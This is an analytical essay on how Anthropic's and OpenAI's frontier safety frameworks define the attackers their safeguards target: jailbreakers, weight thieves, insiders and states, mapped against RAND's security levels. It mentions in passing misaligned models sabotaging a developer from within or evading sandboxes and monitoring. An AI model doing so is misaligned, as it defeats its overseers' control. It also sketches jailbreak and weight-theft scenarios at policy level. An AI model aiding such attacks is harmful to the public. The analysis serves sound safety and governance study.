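# How frontier safety frameworks name and justify the threat actors their safeguards target

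## What does it mean for a safety framework to name a threat actor?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer lists the abilities that would make its models dangerous and the safeguards it will add once a model has them. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind also has one. The frameworks address harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

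Most routes to such harm involve a human, who might ask a model for help with a pathogen or steal the model and run it elsewhere. People in the field call this human a threat actor, a term that can also refer to a group or a state. Every framework rests on assumptions about who the threat actors are. Sometimes the company lists the groups it has in mind, but often it uses only a phrase like "realistic attackers", and the reader has to infer who that includes.

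### From threat model to release decision

The frameworks use different terms but follow much the same steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, describes these steps most fully, and biological weapons are the easiest example.

A safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about. Anthropic describes threat models as combinations of actors, attack pathways, the bottlenecks that a capable model could remove, and types of harm. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that it could not already be brought about at that scale, by that threat actor or for that cost with the tools of 2021. The actor therefore matters from the start, because a synthesis route that is routine for a state laboratory may be net new for a chemistry student.

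The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly tied its lower threshold to helping science graduates and its higher one to helping moderately resourced state programs.

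Both companies are trying to measure uplift, which is the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm from using the model, compared with a stated baseline. Anthropic imagined a person with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise, and compared what that person could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. The uplift from the same model depends on the person imagined and on the baseline, which can be older tools or rival models already on the market.

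Tests of the model also depend on assumptions about an attacker. OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract, so its testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Anthropic told its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and to use whatever fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker could manage.

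Stronger safeguards apply if the model crosses the threshold or the company cannot show that it has stayed below it. Deployment safeguards stop users of a released model from misusing it. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan with four layers of deployment safeguards: access controls, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring after the fact, and jailbreak detection. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives answers it should withhold. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a field, so a single discovery can expose answers across the whole field.

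Security safeguards are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans, so preventing theft takes different tools. Anthropic's plan included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and planting fake weight files as bait for intruders.

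The last step is deciding whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level.

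That link between threshold and safeguard is looser now. A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. If an attacker appears only in the industry column, Anthropic thinks developers should collectively be able to stop that attacker, but it has not promised to do so itself.

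### Beneficiary, jailbreaker and thief

These documents use "threat actor" for three roles and do not always distinguish them. The beneficiary would gain uplift, so their abilities set the threshold. The jailbreaker tries to get past the deployment safeguards. The thief tries to steal the weights. One person may fill all three roles, but the roles may also belong to different people.

In an invented example, a company releases a model that could walk a beginner through dangerous virology, and protects it with a classifier that blocks such conversations. Ana, a laboratory technician who has a biology degree and holds a grudge, spends a weekend trying to get round the classifier and gives up. Ben has no interest in viruses but enjoys breaking chatbots. After three weeks he finds a universal jailbreak and posts it on a forum, where Ana copies it. Carl, a systems administrator at the company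 who is in debt, copies the model's weights without encountering the classifier and sells them to a buyer, who runs the model on rented computers.

The classifier was effective against Ana acting alone, weak against Ben and useless against Carl. Suppose the company now requires two employees to approve any access to the weights. This may well stop Carl but does nothing about Ben.

The beneficiary's skill is therefore a poor guide to the skill that a safeguard must withstand. If novices worked alone, safeguards that defeat novices would be enough for a threshold about novices. But once jailbreaks circulate, novices can use ones that other people found, so the safeguard has to hold against the best jailbreaker who is willing to share.

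Anthropic relied on this distinction in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders whom its security safeguards had to stop. It explained that its threat model for novices involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. The reasoning is sensible, but a thief can also publish stolen weights, and a patch cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These leaks are consistent with Anthropic's claim about which route is more likely, but they mean that theft can also give novices access to an unguarded model.

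OpenAI's framework treats jailbreakers and thieves separately, with safeguards against malicious users and security controls against theft. It has a third set of safeguards for a misaligned model that causes harm by itself. Anthropic's 2026 policy mostly combines jailbreaking and theft. For each weapons threshold, it calls for a strong argument that the relevant people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". This wording focuses on who ultimately does the harm, which is a reasonable priority, but it is less clear about whether the same person breaks the safeguard.

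### Why a developer has to assume some attacker

No safeguard stops every attacker, so a claim that a safeguard works is incomplete without a description of the attacker it is meant to stop. Similarly, whether a lock works depends on the burglar's tools and how much time he has.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker, and whether the result counts as a pass depends on which threat actor the developer had in mind. OpenAI lists "success per resources" as one measure of how well a safeguard holds up. Suppose skilled testers need 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak. A hobbyist with one free weekend will probably fail, but five people working on it full time for a month have about 800 hours and will probably succeed.

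Anthropic's 2025 policy required red-teaming to show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A footnote left open the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark, because these would depend on factors such as the quality of monitoring and the speed of response to jailbreaks. That is reasonable, since safeguards work in combination, but it makes the requirement depend mostly on how "realistic" is interpreted.

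How well monitoring works depends on the attacker just as much. A ban hurts somebody with one identity and one credit card far more than an organisation that can open accounts in bulk, so OpenAI suggests testing how many accounts red-teamers can create before anyone notices. A developer that closes each jailbreak within days badly disrupts a weapons project that needs months of troubleshooting, but someone who needs only a single answer may get it before the developer fixes the jailbreak.

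Access matters most. Developers exempt some trusted customers from parts of the safeguards and let others fine-tune models, which means training them further on the customers' own data. Anthropic warned that its red-team test might be impossible to pass if untrusted users could fine-tune without moderation, because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

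A definition of a threat actor should therefore specify the actor's skill, money, time and access. The most concrete scale in use that does this comes from RAND's 2024 report, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It has five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is defined by the class it should stop.

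| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical actors | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no inside access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 |
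| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; or, for insiders, less money and skill but real access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | State-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
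| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

To build the levels, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class. The scale generally introduces a countermeasure at the lowest level where the corresponding attack becomes feasible. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

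The OC classes describe operations. The same state can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but OC5 operations only very rarely. To place "secure against states" on the scale, a company would therefore have to say how badly the state wants the model.

The levels are also weaker guarantees than their names suggest. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the relevant attacks (from SL2 upwards, usually only "most" of them), and SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. RAND's feasibility scores also apply to a single operation, so a persistent attacker has a better chance of success than the scores indicate. If one attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. The budgets can be misleading for states, which often already own the tools they need and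 pay little extra to reuse them. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5.

The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the five classes unchanged and applies them to the theft of research know-how. Anthropic's 2026 policy cites SL4 as roughly the level of security the industry would need at its more demanding thresholds.

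However, RAND wrote the scale for theft and expressly excluded the misuse of a model through its ordinary product. Some of its measures affect users, such as limits on the number of queries, but their purpose is to prevent someone from copying the model through its answers. RAND defines the classes by the resources that matter for a break-in: hackers, spies, infrastructure and legal cover. A brilliant virologist who cannot hack has no obvious place among them, and neither does Ben. When a company says it meets SL3, the public learns something about its protection against Carl but very little about its protection against the other two.

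Most of the frameworks' explicit exclusions of states appear in security rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded state programs that specifically target the company from its security standard for ASL-3, the tier of safeguards that its novice threshold triggered. The reason it gave was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these programs' ability to do harm. That reason concerns what states could do with the model, although the security standard is meant to prevent theft.

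The deployment standard in the same document has no such list. Under that section alone, a state-backed user of the product might be in scope if their access and resources count as "realistic". But an earlier summary table describes both standards together as protection against misuse and theft "by non-state adversaries". The two passages are consistent if "realistic" was meant to exclude states, but Anthropic did not say so.

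## Which attackers do Anthropic's safeguards target, and which do they exclude?

Anthropic has set states apart from other attackers since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it has drawn the line between them in different places. When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, its example of deliberate misuse was "terrorists or state actors" creating bioweapons. But in the policy itself, Anthropic expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first, and it designed ASL-3, then a tier for future models, around those attackers.

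In a footnote, Anthropic included hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies among these attackers, but excluded about ten non-state groups with "state-level resourcing or backing", which it did not name. It deferred safeguards against those groups and against states to "higher ASLs", stricter tiers that it had not yet written.

ASL-3 security still covered states. It had to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states impossible "without significant expense", which is a modest demand because states can afford a great deal. For ASL-4, Anthropic sketched a much stronger standard, under which theft would be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors" even if many employees and the model itself helped them.

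The 2023 text was also more specific about jailbreaking than later versions. It required that world-class experts and prompt engineers attack a deployment for dozens of hours per topic without getting significant help with catastrophic misuse. Although this requirement described testers rather than attackers, readers could tell from it roughly how strong an attack the safeguards had to survive. By 2025 the phrase "realistic access levels and resources" had replaced it.

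### Who might steal the weights

Anthropic rewrote the security standard in October 2024. According to its changelog, the rewrite clarified which actors were in and out of scope. The lists appear in full in version 2.2, from May 2025, and the only change to them that the changelogs record between those dates concerned insiders.

Anthropic's safeguards targeted hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic excluded two groups. The first was state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by compromising an insider or using a novel attack chain (a new sequence of steps leading from a first foothold to the weights). The second was the "~10" non-state actors from 2023, whom Anthropic now also described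 as able to build novel attack chains from zero-days (software flaws the maker does not yet know about).

A state's hackers are therefore in scope if they happen upon one of Anthropic's servers while scanning the internet for unpatched ones, but out of scope if they choose Anthropic as their target and build something new for the attack. The distinction makes some sense, because a defence against ordinary techniques works whoever uses them. But a state that wanted the weights would presumably target the company, so the state attacks that remain in scope are probably the less important ones. The 2023 line about "significant expense" was also removed, a change that goes beyond clarification.

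Anthropic justified both exclusions by saying that further testing "should confirm" that these groups would gain little from the model. This reasoning depends on how the two CBRN thresholds worked together.

The lower threshold, CBRN-3, covered people with basic technical backgrounds, such as science graduates. The higher one, CBRN-4, covered substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic defined this uplift as bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

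When a model reached the CBRN-3 threshold, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards and also tested the model for CBRN-4. If the model was well short of CBRN-4, states would gain little from having it, so Anthropic saw no need to keep the weights from them. Otherwise, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards.

This argument is coherent, but the test is narrower than the exclusion. A model can help a state program without "substantially" uplifting it. The test also covers only CBRN weapons, and a state might want the weights for cyber operations or to speed up its own AI development. Anthropic partly addressed the risk to AI development by requiring security against state-level thieves "at minimum" at AI R&D-5, its top threshold for automated AI research. It had no equivalent requirement for cyber operations.

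For a few months, Anthropic had no state threshold to test against. The October 2024 text, preserved as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in ETO AGORA's database of AI governance documents, has a single CBRN threshold, which covers people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic added the threshold for state programs in March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3, so the gap had little practical effect. Still, "should confirm" is a forecast, so whether the exclusion was justified depended on the tests that followed.

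### Who might misuse the product

The deployment standard had no such lists, and only the summary table in version 2.2 suggested that it too was aimed at non-state adversaries. Later that month, Anthropic came closer to saying this explicitly.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it described both the deployment and security parts of the standard as "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". A footnote to the announcement said that "the ASL-3 Standard" does not cover sophisticated insiders, or nation-state threats unless they use non-novel attack chains. Read literally, this excludes a state-backed user with a new jailbreak as well as a state-backed thief.

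Anthropic may not have meant this. The footnote is attached to a sentence about security controls, and "attack chain" and "insider" are security terms. The executive summary of version 2.2 also suggests a different reading, because it mentions non-state attackers only in connection with theft and asks that deployment safeguards withstand "persistent attempts to misuse the capability" without specifying whose attempts.

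The safeguards' design is perhaps better evidence than the wording of which attackers Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic aimed them at extended, end-to-end help with CBRN weapons, and at first only biological ones. It did not try to stop jailbreaks that work for only some questions. This approach is suited to stopping novices, who need guidance through the whole process and will struggle if the model stops helping halfway. A state laboratory already knows most of the process and is more likely to be stuck on one or two hard steps, so a narrow jailbreak may be enough. Even without a list of excluded groups, the safeguards are much better suited to stopping novices than states.

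The assumed attacker matters when the company decides how much effort its testers should put in before it calls a safeguard adequate. The classifier itself treats a government scientist who asks for help with a pathogen the same as anyone else, because it does not check who employs the user. Version 2.2 contains one clue about the assumed attacker's resources. In its rules for measuring what a model can do, Anthropic considered techniques available to "a moderately resourced group" that does not need large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. If "realistic" meant the same thing in the jailbreak tests, the assumed attacker had far more resources than a hobbyist and far fewer than a major state.

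### The insider exclusion

Before version 2.2, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a state had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised, a change it called a minor revision.

How minor it was depends on the word "sophisticated", which here describes an insider's access rather than their skill. According to a footnote in version 2.2, insiders are sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Insiders with neither are "basic".

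Carl, the indebted systems administrator in the earlier example, would thus count as a sophisticated insider even if he only copied a file. The in-scope list still included "internal employees", but only those who would first have to get into systems they had no permission to use, so it excluded the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic explained its reasons in the changelog, arguing that universal jailbreaks are the more likely route for novices and that the few employees capable of stealing a model do not significantly affect the level of risk. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it argued that the danger is generally that the AI sabotages the company from within, which does not depend on anyone stealing weights.

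The second of these is convincing within limits. The point about small numbers is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights. Still, having few people with access does make theft less likely, and a thief who sells to one buyer does not give thousands of novices the model. RAND's scale includes insiders with real access in OC3, the class of attackers that SL3 should stop, so ASL-3 security after May 2025 excluded people whom the similarly named RAND level covers.

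The lists are also unclear about cloud companies, whose data centres may hold the weights. A technician at such a company is not one of Anthropic's internal employees, but might count as part of a corporate espionage team if the company told him to steal the weights. If he acted alone, he would fit none of the categories well. Anthropic did have to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard.

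Anthropic's controls may stop more people than its scope lists suggest. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights and early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so a slow enough connection gives the company time to notice the copying. Both measures would hinder Carl. Anthropic excluded more sophisticated insiders from its scope, so it did not claim that its controls would stop them, but it wrote that it would keep improving its protections against them.

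### Plans and recommendations since February 2026

The current scheme dates from version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic explains in an appendix that specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", so it now prefers to set out what argument a developer should make about risk and which actors that argument should cover.

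It does this in the table that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The main reason it gives for the split is that overall risk depends on several developers, so if the careful ones pause, the careless ones set the pace. Three of the table's four rows involve human attackers, and the fourth concerns misaligned AI.

| Threshold in version 3.4 | Whom the industry should guard against | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
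|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical backgrounds make non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; study the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers |
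| Automate or dramatically accelerate research, for now AI research | All users, including those backed by "top-tier states"; insiders with the highest levels of access | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse internal AI development; improve red-teaming and alignment tests; publish Risk Reports |

Anthropic writes that it expects to continuously meet the industry recommendation in the first row, although it cannot guarantee this against attackers who adapt. It gives no such assurance for the other two rows. Anthropic's own planned protection therefore covers roughly the same attackers as ASL-3 did, and better-resourced attackers appear mainly in the industry recommendations.

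The recommendation in the first row is looser on theft than Anthropic's own practice. It calls for precautions against "opportunistic theft", and in version 2.2 stopping most opportunistic attackers was the aim of ASL-2, the tier below ASL-3. So a developer could perhaps satisfy the recommendation with less security than Anthropic has promised to maintain.

The third row covers insiders again, this time without exemptions. A developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with maximal access would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could catch an insider, but Anthropic does not commit to showing that it would.

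In its plans, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research projects to find unusual ways of securing models against "the world's best-resourced attackers", and in April 2026 it announced that it had launched them. These projects do not require a model to have a certain level of protection.

Anthropic set a similar goal for jailbreaks in February 2026. It wanted an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says this could help the company "stay ahead of even state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams. Anthropic marked the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This is useful progress on the deployment side, where the 2025 policy had not mentioned state attackers separately. But the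 benchmark was a few hundred bounty hunters, and matching them shows little about a state team with more money and patience.

For the second and third rows, Anthropic suggests security of roughly SL4, adjusted to the strongest plausible threat actors who are not bound by a credible safety regime. In the third row, it adds that actors inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. A rival developer, or conceivably a state, could therefore stop being a relevant attacker by joining such a regime.

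### When the state recommendation applies

Anthropic has committed to something like the recommendations in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which seems to be the situation Anthropic worries about most.

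These conditions became much less hypothetical in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus that Anthropic amended on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the one on 9 November was about a single model and the one on 10 November was about where the company's research is heading.

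The nearest equivalent in version 2.2 was AI R&D-5, which also concerned a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic measured the pace differently, and a projected doubling was enough to cross the threshold. Crossing it would have triggered the requirement for security against state-level thieves. Under version 3.4, a similar finding leads only to the company plans in the table and a recommendation to the industry.

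A footnote to the old requirement allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Even so, state-level security was the default, and Anthropic would have had to justify departing from it. It is now a recommendation that binds the company only under certain conditions.

### From state programs to well-resourced teams

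The biggest change in who Anthropic assumes would benefit concerns novel weapons. The phrase "moderately resourced state programs", used in 2025, now appears only in the changelog. Anthropic last revised the threshold in version 3.3, in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic's threshold now depends on whether the model can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The attacker it considers is a "well-resourced team", such as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, but would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if no AI were better than the best models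 of 2023.

This covers more kinds of attacker than version 2.2. A rich sect, a criminal organisation or a small state's weapons program could be a well-resourced team. Anthropic adds that it means teams that real-world threat actors could realistically have.

The new test also covers fewer kinds of help. In 2025 Anthropic counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as a form of uplift, so a model that only made an established state program much faster could have crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, the test is whether the team still needs the specialist. A major state probably employs several such people already, so a model that is good at speeding up experts but bad at replacing them could save it years of work without crossing the threshold.

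The 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two weapons rows in version 3.4 cover only the first two. Version 3.4 mentions weapons development in general as an example under automated research, but Anthropic's evaluations there focus on AI research for now. Since only states have ever built nuclear weapons, this change removes one more place where the policy would have had to consider states.

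### Cyberattacks

Anthropic has gradually dropped cyber misuse from its policy. In 2023 it required red-teaming to cover cybersecurity as well as CBRN risks, and suggested that a model might belong in ASL-4 if AI became the main source of danger in an area such as cyberattacks.

Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold, only an "ongoing assessment". Anthropic was concerned about models that could find chains of zero-days, write complex malware or run large intrusions that are hard to detect. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider restricting access to the most capable ones. It did not specify an attacker or any required safeguards. It explained that the right threshold was still unclear and that the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stricter safeguards unnecessary.

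Version 3.4 has no cyber entry. Anthropic notes that other policies, including the Usage Policy (its general rules for customers), cover risks outside the framework's scope. Anthropic also monitors how people use its products. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The new product described in the paper lets business customers keep the data needed for this monitoring in cloud storage that they control.

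This kind of monitoring can catch both state hackers and fraudsters. But the scaling policy does not set a level of cyber ability at which monitoring becomes mandatory, and there is no stated attacker against whom an outsider could judge the monitoring.

The lack of a cyber threshold also matters for weight security. Version 2.2 distinguished the ten excluded groups partly by their ability to build novel attack chains from zero-days. An ordinary criminal gang could gain that ability by using a model that can find such chains, and it would still be in scope because it lacks a state's resources. ASL-3 security would then have to stop the kind of attack that Anthropic had associated with the groups it excluded.

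## Which attackers do OpenAI's safeguards target?

Unlike Anthropic's security standard, OpenAI's frameworks do not list attackers. OpenAI mentions them in passing when it defines a capability threshold, explains the reason for it, or gives an example of misuse. These mentions make it fairly clear which attackers the company is worried about for biological weapons, but leave them mostly unspecified for cyberattacks and theft of the model weights.

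### Novices, experts and "anyone"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research. It graded each risk from low to critical. In version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels, dropped persuasion and replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement. The table shows who, if anyone, the model would help at each threshold.

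| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, High | "an expert" who develops a novel threat, or "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" who creates a CBRN threat | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", who create known biological or chemical threats |
| Weapons, Critical | "an expert" who develops a highly dangerous novel threat, or "anyone" who creates a known one; nobody, if the model can do all the laboratory work itself | "an expert" who develops a highly dangerous novel threat; nobody, if the model can do all the laboratory work itself |
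| Cyber, High | No actor: the model finds valuable exploits by itself, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | No actor: the model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Cyber, Critical | No actor: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or runs a novel attack from a high-level goal | No actor: the model does the same in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or runs a novel attack from a high-level goal |
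| Persuasion, High and Critical | No actor: the model matches "a country-wide change agent", or can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest | Not tracked |
| Autonomy or self-improvement, High and Critical | No actor | No attacker: High means that the model is like an assistant for "every OpenAI researcher" |

The weapons thresholds changed in two ways. In 2023, a model that helped an expert develop even a weak novel threat counted as High, because OpenAI saw weak threats as an early sign of catastrophic ones. Version 2 counts only highly dangerous novel threats, and rates a model that helps an expert develop one as Critical. A model that could help somebody with no training make a known weapon was Critical in 2023 but would be High under version 2.

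Both changes fit OpenAI's new definitions of the levels. High now means a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means it creates a new kind of danger. The level therefore depends mainly on the weapon, and less than before on the attacker's skill.

Neither version requires safeguards for a model that only helps experts make known weapons. The 2023 version rated such a model Medium, a level at which OpenAI allowed release. OpenAI considered the risk limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". The concern for reputation that may restrain a university virologist will not restrain a scientist whose government wants the weapon. OpenAI dropped the Medium level in 2025 because it had played no part in practice. So a model could give a state laboratory a lot of help with a known agent without crossing any threshold. Once a model can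 help novices, though, the safeguards should also block the same requests from experts.

Version 2 distinguishes state from non-state attackers only at the High threshold for weapons, where OpenAI describes the danger as more frequent "biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors". At the Critical level, OpenAI describes the danger as "proliferating the ability" to create an agent that could kill millions, which could mean proliferation to terrorists, states or both.

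### Cyber thresholds without an attacker

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do to a target, which is partly reasonable. If a model can break into a well-defended system "without human intervention", the user's skill hardly matters, and in 2023 OpenAI noted that such an ability would be useful to "actors of many skill levels". The attacker may also be the model itself. Version 2 warns that a model able to get around sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. For this reason, High cyber capability also triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally at large scale.

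Still, the High threshold for cybersecurity is hard to pin down because it doesn't name an attacker. A model can meet it by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, but a flaw that a criminal gang would pay for may be useless to an intelligence agency that has a better one. The weapons thresholds are easier to test. In 2023 OpenAI sketched experiments in which biology undergraduates and people with doctorates would write instructions for making a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others also using GPT.

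OpenAI first named an actor, small organizations, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to show how it complies with American and European AI rules. The framework sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none so far for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk it covers. The second cyber tier is almost the same as the High threshold, except that the model must now provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

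OpenAI does not define "small". A ransomware gang would presumably qualify, as would the team of ten professionals in RAND's OC3 class, but a major state's hacking agency would not. A model that helps a gang will usually help the agency too, but a model that speeds up elite hackers might be too hard for anyone else to use well. Such a model could stay in the first tier, which already allows "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods. The third tier repeats the Critical threshold, again without naming an actor.

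The first CBRN tier covers experts, the second covers novices, and the third returns to experts. In the first tier, a model gives experts "minor uplift" or lowers barriers for them. OpenAI's examples include step-by-step procedures with specific parameters. The second tier repeats the 2025 definition of novices, and OpenAI adds that getting advice from the model would be like talking directly to a specialist. In the third tier, the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can make a biological threat without human help.

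This document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The lower bar has not changed which attackers OpenAI describes, because the upper two CBRN tiers copy the 2025 thresholds. In principle, though, it should bring in weaker attackers, since killing 50 people is easier than killing thousands.

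### Why nuclear weapons get less attention

The 2023 thresholds covered nuclear and radiological weapons together with biological and chemical ones. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds.

It gave two main reasons. The first is that making a nuclear weapon is hard because it takes fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise, much of it classified. The second is that a private company cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI repeats both reasons almost word for word in the 2026 document.

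The difficulty of obtaining nuclear materials is a good reason to worry less about terrorists, but it applies far less to a state with a reactor program and scientists who hold security clearances. Secrecy around nuclear weapons prevents OpenAI from testing its models properly, which is not evidence that the models are safe. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and has promised to prioritize nuclear research and consult US national security officials. Meanwhile, it trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they refuse.

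The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI sets thresholds only for measurable dangers, so a nuclear danger that only people with security clearances can measure may have no thresholds, however severe it is. The research category does cover a model that could significantly accelerate a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That might describe a state hiding a weapons program from inspectors, but OpenAI names no actor.

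### How strong an attack the safeguards must survive

In its 2025 appendix on malicious users, OpenAI gives two examples: "professional hackers" who automate and scale up cyberattacks, and "terrorists" who use a model to debug the development of a biological weapon. The examples do not exclude other attackers. State-backed hackers are also professionals, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had them in mind.

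OpenAI can argue that its safeguards are sufficient by showing that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. One or more of these arguments must address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework itself contains no pass marks. Its suggested tests include jailbreak bounties, the time needed to fix a new jailbreak, and how often monitors miss misuse or raise false alarms.

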